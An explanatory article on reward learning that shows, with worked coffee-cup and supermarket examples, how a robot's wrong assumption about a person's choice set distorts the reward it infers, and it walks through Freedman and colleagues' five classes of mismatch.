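# Human and robot choice sets in reward learning: what happens when they differ

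## Learning a reward from what a person chooses

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that a robot or other artificial agent uses to infer from human behaviour what it should try to achieve. The behaviour may be demonstrating the task, judging which of two attempts was better, or switching the robot off. Many of these methods treat the behaviour as a choice from a set of options, called the *choice set*, that reveals something about what the person values. The inference depends on the choice set because the same act can mean something quite different if the person had no good alternatives. But the robot often cannot observe the choice set and has to assume one. *Choice set misspecification* occurs when the robot interprets feedback as a choice from one set of options but the person chose from another.

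A *reward function* gives a number to each thing a robot might do, with higher numbers for what people want more. It usually gives the number to a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in a whole attempt at a task, such as every position of a robot arm from when it lifts a cup of coffee until it sets the cup down. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an agent by trial and error, searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward, so somebody has to supply the reward function first.

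Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each spill it wipes up, it can raise its score by knocking over cups, because the designer rewarded the act of cleaning instead of a clean floor. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still describes reward design as a fundamental challenge. Some work tries to make hand design more systematic. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) guides non-experts from a plain-language description of a task to a short list of measurable outcomes. The last step still learns from choices, since it sets the weight of each outcome by asking the person which trajectories they prefer.

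The alternative is to learn the whole reward function from people. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes the two best-known ways to do this. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task (a *demonstration*), and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that performance, or something close to it, is near-optimal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares pairs of the agent's attempts and picks the better one in each, and the algorithm fits a reward function that reproduces those picks.

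### Reward-rational choice

By 2020 researchers were also inferring rewards from physical corrections, spoken instructions and the state in which people had left a room. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single description for all of these sources, in which a piece of feedback is an option that the person chose, more or less rationally, from a choice set C.

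Rewards are defined over trajectories, but much human feedback is not a trajectory. For example, a reward function over robot movements cannot score the sentence "Do not go over the water". Jeon and colleagues therefore add a *grounding function*, written ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. A demonstration is already a trajectory, so ψ maps it to itself. For an instruction, ψ returns all the trajectories that comply with it, each equally likely.

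The model of the person is then the *Boltzmann-rational* one, in which better options are exponentially more probable:

P(c_H | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c_H))) / Z

Here c_H is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward function, and Z is the normalising sum of exp(β · r(ψ(c))) over every option c in C. (Where an option stands for several possible trajectories, the expected reward replaces r.) The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the formula becomes a constraint that the chosen option must have a reward at least as high as every other option in C.

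The Boltzmann formula is much older than robot learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces it to models of discrete choice, which psychologists first used to study how people tell stimuli apart and transport researchers later used to study how people travel around cities. One derivation supposes that the person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and takes whichever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice between two options has exactly the Boltzmann form. Another derivation, from Jeon and colleagues, supposes only that the person's choices fall short of the best reward by a certain amount on average. The distribution that adds no further assumptions is again the Boltzmann one, with a lower β for a larger shortfall.

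Neither derivation shows that real people choose this way. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually fix β at one value for everybody, as if human error were uniform random noise, although cognitive biases push judgements in particular directions. They propose lowering β for the judgements that look biased. This addresses people choosing badly among the options in front of them but not a wrong list of options, and the formula depends just as much on the list, since Z is computed over the whole list. Zeng and colleagues describe a close relative of the formula and name its assumption of "complete information on the menu of available choices" as a limitation.

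Learning is Bayes' rule applied to this model. The robot starts with a *belief*, meaning a probability P(r) for each candidate reward function, and multiplies each probability by how well that candidate explains the feedback:

P(r | c_H, C) ∝ P(c_H | r, C) · P(r)

If several pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply. Calculating the belief exactly is often infeasible, so practitioners approximate it or use the single reward function that fits best.

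This update can depend heavily on C. Suppose someone buys chocolate at an ice cream shop. They may like all flavours equally, or they may value chocolate 3 units more than any other flavour. With β = 1, if the shop sold two flavours, the probability of choosing chocolate is 50% under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second, so the purchase favours the second by 1.9 to 1. If the shop sold ten flavours, the probabilities are 10% and 69%, and the purchase favours the second hypothesis by 6.9 to 1.

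People give too little weight to the size of the menu when they judge how much someone else likes what they chose. A Chicago Booth video describes a 2025 paper by Beidi Hu and her co-authors, who ran six online experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In the first, participants either picked a side dish from a menu of two or six, or watched somebody else pick. Choosers liked their dish more when it came from the longer menu, but observers' predictions of how much the chooser would like it depended much less on the menu's length. A robot that uses the Boltzmann formula does account for the length of the menu, but it uses the menu its designers specified as C, which may not be the one the person chose from.

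### Explicit and implicit choice sets

Sometimes the designers know the choice set because they wrote it. Jeon and colleagues list choice sets and groundings for ten kinds of feedback, one of them hypothetical. Three of these are enough to show the range.

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown to the person | The trajectory itself |
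| Demonstration | All trajectories the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Switching off | "Off", or doing nothing | Off: the robot's movement up to that moment, then standing still. Nothing: the trajectory the robot was about to complete |

In a comparison, the choice set is *explicit* because the person sees both trajectories on the screen. With a demonstration or an off switch, the set is *implicit*. Nobody lists the person's options, so the robot has to assume what else they could have done, and what it learns depends on that assumption. For example, if a person could have done nothing but pressed the switch, the robot can infer that they thought it better for the robot to stand still than to finish what it was doing.

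Implicit sets are attractive because the person can search more options than an experimenter could list. A comparison shows that the person prefers one trajectory to one other, while a demonstration, taken at face value, shows that they prefer it to everything else in the set, which can give the robot much more information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small simulated task. With five queries of each feedback type, demonstrations ruled out more candidate rewards than comparisons, corrections or emergency stops did, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons did best. The extra information from a demonstration is valid only if the person could have produced the alternatives; otherwise the robot treats options they never had as ones they rejected.

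Jeon and colleagues write of the implicit set that "since it is not explicitly observed, we may get it wrong", and that the inferred reward may suffer. For example, a robot could wrongly assume that someone who has left the room has decided to let it carry on. Even when the person is standing next to the robot, a set with only two options, switching it off or letting it carry on, may be too small. Jeon and colleagues note that a person who turns the robot off has also passed over correcting it or telling it what to do.

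The framework is still in use, and recent papers fill the choice set C for demonstrations in different ways. Jeon and colleagues include every possible trajectory. Larian and colleagues break a demonstration into single steps and compare each action with the others available at that point. Brown and colleagues compare the demonstration with trajectories produced by the learning agent, because the full set is huge and possibly infinite. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which uses simulated feedback, compares demonstrations with trajectories from agents that act at random, and reports that this worked better than using other mediocre behaviour. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they make different assumptions about what the demonstrator turned down. At least two were made for tractability or training performance, and what the demonstrator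 was able to do played little part.

### The shopper and the peanuts

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study the wrong choice set as a problem in its own right. Their introductory example is a supermarket that stocks two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap, looks dull and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot watching assumes that the shopper saw both packs, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

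C_H is the human's choice set, the options that the person could have given, noticed or considered, and C_R is the set that the robot assumes. In the shop, C_H holds one pack and C_R holds two. The cheap pack was on the shelf and within reach, but it is not in C_H because the shopper never considered it. So C_H can be narrower than what is physically possible, and a robot with a perfect map of the shop could still get C_H wrong.

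An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, equally probable at the start. Under the first, the flashy pack is worth 2 units more to the shopper than the plain one, and under the second it is worth 2 units less. Let β be 1. With both packs in C_R, the probability of buying the flashy pack is 88% under the first candidate and 12% under the second, so one purchase raises the robot's belief that the shopper prefers flashy packs from 50% to 88%. After five such purchases, the belief is above 99.99%. If the robot uses the true set C_H, which contains only one pack, the numerator equals Z and the purchase has a probability of 1 whatever the shopper values. The belief then correctly stays at 50% however many packs the shopper buys, because the purchases reveal nothing about the shopper's taste in packaging.

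Adjusting the rationality parameter β does little to fix this. The shopper chose perfectly from the options they noticed, but a robot that assumes a higher β will only become more confident in its mistake. A lower β would reduce the error, but if the robot applies it to all of the shopper's choices, it will learn less from the ones it understood correctly.

This is one kind of mismatch among several (Freedman and colleagues distinguish five), and the harm differs greatly from kind to kind.

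### Two meanings of "the robot's choice set"

The robot's choice set, C_R, is the set of things the robot assumes the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues say that it is "distinct from the robot's action space", which is the set of things the robot itself can do. In the supermarket example, C_R contains two packs of peanuts even if the robot can't pick them up or buy them.

Confusing C_R with the set of actions the robot itself can take leads to mistakes about when C_R is misspecified. Suppose a person stands on a chair to dust a high shelf while a wheeled robot watches. The robot cannot climb, but the person's choice is still in C_R as long as the robot's model of people includes climbing on chairs. A difference between the two bodies therefore does not by itself mean that C_R is misspecified. Giving the robot legs would not change C_R, because C_R depends on the robot's model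 of the person rather than on the robot's body.

Still, the two meanings are connected, since a robot's own abilities are a convenient first guess at what a person can do. The guess is especially natural when people teach by steering the robot. They can then show only trajectories that the robot can execute, so the robot's abilities set an outer limit on C_H. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, observe that existing methods often use this limit as their estimate of C_H, assuming that the person could have given any demonstration consistent with the robot's dynamics (how its body can move).

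Their example is an assistive robot arm that a user steers with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. An expert could keep the cup level, but the arm has many joints to coordinate, and this user spills at least 75% of the coffee even when trying their best. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between two opposite rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling, and C_R includes everything the arm can do, from spilling no coffee to spilling all of it. The demonstration spills more than most of those alternatives, so for any β above zero the robot infers that the user wanted the coffee spilled. If C_R had included only what this user could manage, from a 75% spill upwards, the same trajectory would have been the most careful one available and would have counted as evidence for keeping the cup upright.

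## How a wrong choice set changes the inferred reward

The robots watching the shopper and the coffee carrier both go wrong in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. The numerator, exp(β · r(ψ(c_H))), depends on the option the person chose and on the candidate reward r, but not on what else was available. The choice set affects only the denominator, the normalising sum Z, which also depends on r and so can be written as Z(r, C).

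A robot that knows the true set C_H forms the correct belief:

P(r | c_H, C_H) ∝ P(r) · exp(β · r(ψ(c_H))) / Z(r, C_H)

A robot that assumes C_R divides by Z(r, C_R) instead and leaves everything else the same. The two beliefs therefore differ only by the ratio of the two sums:

P(r | c_H, C_R) ∝ P(r | c_H, C_H) · Z(r, C_H) / Z(r, C_R)

So the mistaken belief is the correct belief with each candidate's probability multiplied by Z(r, C_H) / Z(r, C_R) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Jonnavittula and Losey write the error in this form, but it follows directly from the update rule that both papers use. The formula holds only if C_R contains c_H, which the robot can ensure by adding whatever it has just seen the person do.

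The same ratio appears when economists estimate what people value from what they buy. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, derive it and show that if C_R contains all of C_H plus extra options, the ratio is the probability that a person with reward r, offered everything in C_R, would pick something from C_H. In the supermarket example, the ratio is 88% for a shopper who prefers the flashy pack and 12% for one who prefers the plain pack, which turns the correct belief of 50% into the robot's mistaken 88%.

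### The coffee example in numbers

The effect is easy to calculate in an invented version of Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example. The share of coffee left in the cup at the end can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Two candidate rewards are equally likely beforehand. Under "keep the coffee" the reward equals the share left, and under "spill the coffee" it equals minus that share. With a rationality parameter β of 4, a person who wants to keep the coffee and can manage all five levels will deliver a full cup 64% of the time.

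Many sets of levels are symmetric about a midpoint m, which means that each level has a partner equally far away on the other side of m. For these sets the belief has a simple form. Let x be the share the person leaves in the cup. The numerators under the two rewards are exp(βx) and exp(−βx), so their ratio is exp(2βx). Because of the symmetry, the ratio of the two normalising sums is exp(2βm). Dividing the first ratio by the second and taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds of "keep the coffee":

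log-odds = 2β(x − m)

Positive log-odds favour "keep", negative log-odds favour "spill", and zero means each has a 50% probability. The robot compares the person's choice with the midpoint of the options it thinks they had. A choice above the midpoint is evidence for keeping the coffee, and a choice below it is evidence for spilling.

Suppose a person can only manage 0 or 0.25, and picks 0.25. If they want to keep the coffee, Z is exp(0) + exp(1) = 3.718, and the probability of picking 0.25 is 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731. If they want to spill it, Z is exp(0) + exp(−1) = 1.368, and the probability is 0.368 / 1.368 = 0.269. The candidates started out equally likely, so the correct probability that the person wants to keep the coffee is 0.731. The formula gives the same answer, since the midpoint is 0.125 and the log-odds are 2 × 4 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 1.

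If the robot assumes that all five levels were possible, the midpoint moves to 0.5, the log-odds fall to −2, and the belief in "keep" is 0.119. The drop comes from the Z ratio. Someone who could manage every level would end up at 0.25 or below only 4% of the time if they wanted to keep the coffee, but 87% of the time if they wanted to spill it, so the robot treats the person's limited skill as evidence about what they want.

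### Added options and missing options

Options wrongly added to C_R count against every reward that would have made them attractive, because the robot assumes a person with such a reward would probably have taken one of them. The size of the error depends more on how attractive the added options are under each candidate reward than on how many there are. If the robot in the coffee example adds only the full cup to the person's real options, its belief in "keep" falls from 0.731 to 0.149, almost as low as if it had added all three missing levels. If it adds only the half-full cup, the belief falls to 0.5.

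Crawford and colleagues measured this kind of error by simulating 1,000 people who each made ten choices from at most five alternatives. They then estimated how strongly the people responded to a feature of the alternatives, where the true strength was 2. When everybody had all five alternatives, the estimate was almost exactly right. When 30% of people had only four but the model treated them as having five, the estimate was too low by 0.525. When those people had only two, it was too low by 1.139, more than half the true value. In another set of simulations, 10% of people lost the alternative that suited them best. The estimate was too low by 0.346 if that alternative was slightly better than the runner-up and by 0.740 if it was much better. The estimates were too low because the model treated good alternatives that people never had as ones they had turned down.

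Options wrongly left out of C_R have the opposite effect. When a person passes up an option they could have taken, that is evidence against rewards that favour it, and a robot that leaves the option out misses this evidence. In the coffee example, suppose someone can manage all five levels and deliberately leaves only 0.25 in the cup. The correct belief in "keep" is then 0.119. A robot that assumes the person could only have managed 0 or 0.25 arrives at 0.731, because it leaves out the three fuller cups they passed up.

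Crawford and colleagues treat missing options as much less serious than added ones. They state that if the assumed set is any subset of the true one, the estimates are still consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the data grow. This relies on the Boltzmann formula, in which the relative odds of two options do not depend on the other options in the set. A comparison among only some of the real options can therefore be valid, though it carries less information.

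But this claim does not hold for every subset, as Guevara (2022) points out in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*. Daniel McFadden's original result, from 1978, requires a correction for how the researcher picked the subset. The correction is unnecessary only if the researcher would have been equally likely to pick that subset whichever of its members the person had chosen. A subset that depends on the choice can break this condition. For example, suppose a robot always takes C_R to be the observed level of coffee and every level below it. Any observed level above zero is then above the midpoint of C_R, so the robot finds evidence for "keep" even when the person is spilling on purpose.

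A set built from somebody's past choices also depends on what they chose, but it can meet the condition. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) shows that the correction fades as the number of past choices grows, as long as the person's behaviour, their options and the features of those options stay the same. The paper gives a formal proof for constant choice probabilities, supported by simulations. These results apply when there are many past choices, but a robot often has to act after seeing only a few.

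### The error repeats with every piece of feedback

The ratio Z(r, C_H) / Z(r, C_R) does not contain c_H, so for given sets the robot makes the same error whichever option the person chooses. In the coffee example with all five levels in C_R, the error subtracts 3 from the log-odds of "keep". The log-odds fall from 1 to −2 if the limited user leaves 0.25 in the cup, and from −1 to −4 if they leave nothing.

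Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove the error either. When the person gives N independent pieces of feedback from the same set, the robot multiplies N likelihoods, so the normalising sum in the denominator is raised to the power N, as in Jonnavittula and Losey's learning rule. The error factor is then also raised to the power N. Each coffee demonstration makes the odds of "keep" too low by another factor of exp(3), or about 20, so after three demonstrations they are too low by a factor of about 8,100. The demonstrations also add real evidence, so the robot's final belief depends on whether the evidence or the error grows faster.

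A wrong choice set does not distort the robot's belief if the ratio is the same for every candidate reward, because the rescaling then cancels the ratio. Suppose the person can manage 0.25 or 0.75 and the robot assumes all five levels. Three of the robot's five options are wrong, but both sets have a midpoint of 0.5, so the robot's belief is correct whatever the person does. The number of wrong options is therefore a poor measure of how bad a misspecification is, because the harm depends on how unevenly those options affect the candidate rewards.

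Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in a model of the person can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. The second result is reassuring only where its assumptions hold, and a mistake about the choice set that looks small may not be a small error in the model. Adding a full cup to the coffee user's options changes the list by one item, but the model then gives a 94% probability that a person who wants to keep the coffee will do something this user cannot do.

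### The best option in the assumed set

The inference is simplest when the person chooses perfectly, so that β is infinite. Ignoring ties, the feedback then has probability 1 under every candidate reward that makes c_H the best option in C_R, and probability 0 under every other candidate. The robot therefore infers only that c_H is the best option in C_R. But the person's choice guarantees only that c_H is the best option in C_H, so the harm depends largely on whether c_H is also the best option in C_R.

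If the robot's assumed choice set C_R contains nothing that the person would have liked better than their choice c_H, the true reward survives the update. A wrong C_R can then change only which other candidate rewards survive. Extra options that are worse than c_H make the robot rule out more candidates than the person's choice justifies, which leaves it overconfident, while missing options make it rule out fewer, which leaves it underconfident.

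If C_R contains something better, the conclusion is false and the robot assigns the true reward a probability of zero. No later feedback can reverse this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability by the likelihood, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The robot might still behave well if a reward it hasn't ruled out happens to lead to similar behaviour, but nothing in the update makes that likely.

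A robot that is unsure of the choice set can lower this risk by assuming less about it. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that assumes only a minimum number of options in the set. Suppose there are five levels of coffee, and the person could manage at least two of them and always picks the best one available. From one choice, the robot can conclude only that the chosen level is not the worst of the five for that person. A choice of 0.25 would rule out neither "keep" nor "spill".

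This caution has some empirical support. Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays. In their model, more than three in four households made choices that only make sense if they were choosing from fewer deductibles than the insurer offered. That figure can't be applied to people teaching robots, but it suggests that assuming people consider every available option can be wrong for most of them.

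With a finite β, the robot never completely rules out a candidate reward. If c_H is not the best option in C_R under some candidate, the robot can explain the choice as a mistake, and it treats larger mistakes as less likely. In the coffee example with all five levels in C_R, a choice of 0.25 falls 0.75 short of the best result for "keep" and 0.25 short of the best result for "spill", so the robot favors "spill", which requires the smaller mistake. The most damaging case is when c_H is the worst option in C_R under the true reward, because the robot then takes the choice as evidence that the person prefers c_H to every other option, when the reverse is true. Freedman and colleagues identify this as the situation in which a robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

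### When the options cannot be listed

With five levels of coffee, Z takes a few seconds to calculate by hand. A robot arm can follow infinitely many trajectories, so the sum becomes an integral that is usually impossible to calculate exactly, and the robot needs its value for every candidate reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about the one they want, has the same difficulty. It calls the problem "doubly-intractable", a term from statistics, because the robot has to sum over all possible choices as well as all possible rewards.

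Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, group the existing shortcuts into three:

- Ignore Z and treat it as equal to 1. This is correct only if Z is the same for every candidate reward, which rarely happens.
- Sample trajectories at random and average exp(β · r) over them. The average becomes more accurate with more samples, although a small sample can miss the best trajectories.
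- Use the largest value of exp(β · r) in place of the whole sum. This becomes accurate as β grows, because the best option then dominates the sum.

Ignoring Z can cause large errors. In the coffee example, the belief then depends on whether the designer measures the coffee kept or spilled. If the reward for "keep" is the share left in the cup, a choice of 0.25 gives a belief in "keep" of 0.881. If the reward is instead minus the share spilled, with the sign reversed for "spill", the belief drops to 0.002. Both versions express the same preferences because their rewards differ only by a constant. The full formula gives the same belief for both because the constant also appears in Z and cancels.

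Hoegerman and Losey propose a fourth method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, which moves step by step through the possible rewards and more often accepts those that explain the demonstrations well. At each step it generates an artificial trajectory that a person with the proposed reward might have given. Including this trajectory in the acceptance rule makes the Z terms cancel, so the robot never has to calculate them. In three simulated tasks, each with 100 simulated people giving three demonstrations, this method had the lowest error in the inferred reward and ignoring Z had the highest. In a study in which ten people physically corrected a robot arm, the new method again did better than the other three when the robot took into account that each correction might build on the last.

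These methods help calculate Z for a given choice set, but they do not check whether that set is right. Hoegerman and Losey acknowledge that sampling assumes the robot knows the space of possible trajectories. If the robot samples from everything its arm can do, but the user can manage only a small part of that, more samples will bring the robot closer to the mistaken belief.

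## The five kinds of mismatch

How badly a wrong choice set misleads the robot depends on the kind of mismatch. Freedman and colleagues classify mismatches by how the human's and robot's choice sets overlap and which of them contains the best option.

The best option, c*, is the one with the highest true reward across C_H and C_R. It depends on what the person wants, which the robot doesn't know, and it may be an option the person didn't have.

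Each class has a letter and a number. The letter is A if c* is in both sets and B if it is only in C_R. The number is 1 if C_R is a subset of C_H, 2 if C_R is a superset of C_H, and 3 if the sets overlap but each contains something the other lacks.

| | C_R ⊂ C_H: the robot leaves options out | C_R ⊃ C_H: the robot adds options | Partial overlap: the robot does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| c* in both sets | A1 | A2 | A3 |
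| c* only in C_R | Impossible | B2 | B3 |
| c* only in C_H | Set aside | Impossible | Set aside |

The table that Freedman and colleagues print has only the first two rows. The third row shows the cases they exclude in their text.

### The excluded cases

Two of the nine combinations are impossible by definition. If C_R is a subset of C_H, c* cannot be in C_R alone, so there is no class B1. Similarly, if C_R contains all of C_H, c* cannot be in C_H alone.

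The two combinations marked "set aside" can happen, and in both the person has a better option than any in C_R. Freedman and colleagues leave them out because a person who always picks the best option would pick c*, which would show that C_R was wrong. The paper recommends that the robot then fall back on some safe default behaviour. (A person who makes mistakes might pick something else, and the robot would get no such warning.) For the same reason, all five classes require c_H to be in C_R, which also rules out sets that have nothing in common.

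Instead of falling back on a default, the robot can add the observed trajectory to C_R if it is missing. Jonnavittula and Losey assume that it does, and they call this addition trivial because the robot has already seen the trajectory. Some repair of this kind is hard to avoid when C_R is a finite sample of an arm's trajectories, since the sample will almost never contain the exact movement a person makes.

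If the missing option was c*, adding it puts c* in both sets, so the case moves into one of the A classes or the mismatch disappears. But the person may have done worse than the robot expected. Suppose the robot assumes that everyone can keep the coffee cup at least half full, so C_R is {0.5, 0.75, 1}. The user can only manage 0 or 0.25, and delivers 0.25. This is a clear sign that the robot has misjudged the user's ability. If the robot simply adds 0.25 to C_R, it ignores that sign and ends up in class B3, because C_R still contains the full cup, which the user can't deliver.

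### One coffee example for each class

The coffee example from the previous section illustrates all five classes. The two candidate rewards, "keep the coffee" and "spill the coffee", again start equally likely, and the robot assumes a β of 4. In every row below, the person wants to keep the coffee and delivers the fullest cup they can. The correct belief is the probability the robot would assign to "keep" if it used C_H.

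| Class | C_H | C_R | Cup delivered | Correct belief in "keep" | Robot's belief in "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All five levels | 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| A2 | 0.75, 1 | All five levels | 1 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| A3 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| B2 | 0, 0.25 | All five levels | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| B3 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.047 |

Every set in the table is symmetric about a midpoint m, so the log-odds formula, 2β(x − m), gives the beliefs. In the A3 row, for example, moving from the real options to the assumed ones lowers the midpoint from 0.75 to 0.5, which raises the log-odds from 2 to 4.

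The robot favours "keep" in all three A rows and "spill" in both B rows. With these two candidate rewards, an A mismatch can never make the robot favour "spill", but a B mismatch sometimes does.

### When both sets contain the best option

In the A classes the person can do c*, and a perfect chooser does. Since c* is the best option in the two sets together, it is also the best option in C_R. This follows from Sen's property α, cited by Barseghyan and colleagues, under which an option that is best in one set is also best in any smaller set that contains it. A robot that concludes that c_H is the best option in C_R is therefore right, even though C_R is not the person's actual choice set.

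With a finite β, the robot allows for mistakes and doesn't draw this conclusion outright, but the full cup still can't count against "keep". Suppose C_R has n options. If the person wants to keep the coffee, no option is more probable than the full cup, so its probability is at least 1/n. If the person wants to spill the coffee, the full cup is the worst option, so its probability is at most 1/n. A wrong list can therefore change only how strongly the full cup supports "keep".

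The guarantee is weaker when the robot considers more than two rewards. Suppose it also considers a reward that gives each bit of coffee twice the value that "keep" does. The full cup is the best option under both, but its advantage over the other options is larger under the stronger reward, so "keep" becomes less probable relative to that reward. This would happen with the correct choice set too, but a wrong set can change the size of the drop.

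**A1.** Freedman and colleagues suggest that this class can arise when the person can do more than the robot assumes but the best option is obvious. For example, a skilled user could do anything from emptying the cup to delivering it full, but the robot's designers listed only sensible attempts, which leave at least three quarters of the coffee in the cup. A user who delivers a full cup has passed up several ways of spilling most of it. The robot doesn't take this evidence into account, so it is less confident than it should be.

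More demonstrations make up for this. Each full cup adds 1 to the robot's log-odds instead of 4, so after four cups the robot reaches the belief it should have had after one. But Guevara's warning about subsets that depend on the person's choice still applies. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) acknowledge in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* that they first defined their method of estimating preferences from subsets incorrectly, and they now require the subset to be "symmetric" among its elements.

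**A2.** Suppose the cup has a lid that lets out at most a quarter of the coffee, and the robot doesn't know about the lid. When the user delivers a full cup, the robot gives them credit for avoiding large spills that could not have happened. The two beliefs from A1 are swapped, because the user picks the full cup from either set, so swapping the sets swaps the two calculations.

The robot's guess about the user is correct here, but it is more confident than the evidence justifies. This can matter if it uses its confidence to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. A robot with a 90% confidence threshold would stop after one full cup, although it would need three if it knew about the lid.

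**A3.** Suppose the user picks one of two preset speeds. The slow one delivers a full cup and the fast one spills half of it. The robot doesn't know about the presets and assumes the user could either deliver a full cup or drop it. It has left out a real option, the half-full cup, and added an empty cup that was never possible. Turning down an empty cup is stronger evidence for "keep" than turning down a half-full one, so the robot becomes overconfident.

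Whether the robot becomes overconfident or underconfident depends on which options it gets wrong, so the class of mismatch does not determine the direction. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, A1 tended to make the robot overconfident and A2 underconfident, the opposite of what happens in the table for the coffee example. In that table's A1 row, the robot leaves out mostly poor options, which people who want to spill the coffee would have taken, so it underestimates how strongly a full cup counts against "spill". If the user can deliver 0, 0.75 or 1 and the robot leaves out only 0.75, the mismatch is still A1, but the belief in "keep" rises slightly, from 0.977 to 0.982, because the missing option is a good one that a person who wanted to keep the coffee might easily have picked instead of a full cup.

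### When only the robot's set contains the best option

In the B classes, the robot wrongly assumes that the person could have chosen c*. The person chooses c_H, the best option they have, but C_R contains a better one. A robot that concludes that c_H is the best option in C_R is therefore wrong.

**B2.** The robot's version of the person's choice set includes everything the person could do, plus options they could not. One cause is the person's limited skill. Jonnavittula and Losey consider inexperienced users, elderly users and users with physical disabilities, who often cannot show an assistive robot the behaviour they want.

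Some causes are unrelated to skill. Barseghyan and colleagues list several from economics. A commuter's usual way of travelling may be unavailable that day, a doctor may offer a patient only some of the hospitals, and nobody shopping for a computer knows every model on sale. Memory can also limit the choice. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes a waitress asking for a customer's drink order before the customer has seen a menu. The customer has to build a choice set from memory before choosing, so they can order only what they remember.

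In each case, somebody with the full list of trains, hospitals or drinks could mistake a missing option for a rejected one. The mismatch is B2 if the person would have liked the missing option best, and A2 if they would have made the same choice even with that option.

**B3.** In this class, the robot also leaves out something the person could have done. Suppose a regular customer at a café remembers tea and a hot chocolate that isn't on the menu, but forgets the lemonade, which they would have liked best. They order tea. A robot that takes the printed menu as C_R includes the lemonade but not the hot chocolate, and concludes that the customer prefers tea to lemonade.

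The conclusion about the best option is false in every B case, but the robot's belief about the reward can still favor the correct one. Suppose a user can only drop the cup or deliver it three quarters full, so C_H is {0, 0.75}, and the robot assumes all five levels are available. This is B2, because the full cup is only in C_R. The correct belief in "keep" is 0.953 and the robot's belief is 0.881. The robot wrongly infers the user passed up a full cup, but 0.75 is well above the midpoint of its list, so it treats 0.75 as a slightly suboptimal choice by somebody who wants to keep the coffee.

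The robot can do this only because it allows for human mistakes. If it assumed that people always choose perfectly, it would rule out both "keep" and "spill", because neither could explain a cup three quarters full.

Whether a B mismatch reverses the robot's belief matters more after several demonstrations. Each three-quarters-full cup from the first user adds 2 to the robot's log-odds of "keep". Each quarter-full cup from the second user, whose case is the B2 row of the table, subtracts 2. After three demonstrations, the robot's belief in "keep" is 0.998 with the first user and 0.002 with the second, although both users want the same thing and both mismatches are B2.

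The harm also depends on how much the person would have preferred the missing option. If the user can manage 0 or 0.25 and the robot adds only the half-full cup, the mismatch is still B2, but the belief in "keep" is 0.5 instead of the 0.119 in the table. The robot needs to assume only a small lapse to explain why the user didn't deliver a half-full cup.

### Is B3 worse than B2?

Freedman and colleagues call B3 the most dangerous class, and it had by far the highest average regret in their simulations. They say this is because only in B3 can c_H be the worst option in C_R under the true reward, in which case the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

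In B2, C_R contains everything the person could have done. If those options weren't all equally good, C_R must contain something worse than c_H. The person passed up that worse option, which gives the robot some correct evidence about the reward. In B3, the robot may have left out every option worse than c_H, so C_R contains nothing that makes c_H look good by comparison.

The two B rows of the coffee table differ only in whether C_R includes the empty cup. When it does, the robot can infer that the user avoided something worse than 0.25, and its belief in "keep" is 0.119. Without the empty cup, the user's best attempt ranks below every other option in C_R, and the belief falls to 0.047.

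But this protection can be weak. The B2 row has one worse option and three better ones, and the robot still gets the user's wishes backwards. A B2 mismatch can even do more damage than a B3 one. Suppose the user can manage 0 or 0.25, and C_R is {0.25, 0.5}. This is a B3 mismatch, with c_H the worst option in C_R, but the belief in "keep" is 0.269, more than twice as high as in the B2 row. The robot treats the user as having missed a half-full cup, which is a smaller failure than missing a full one.

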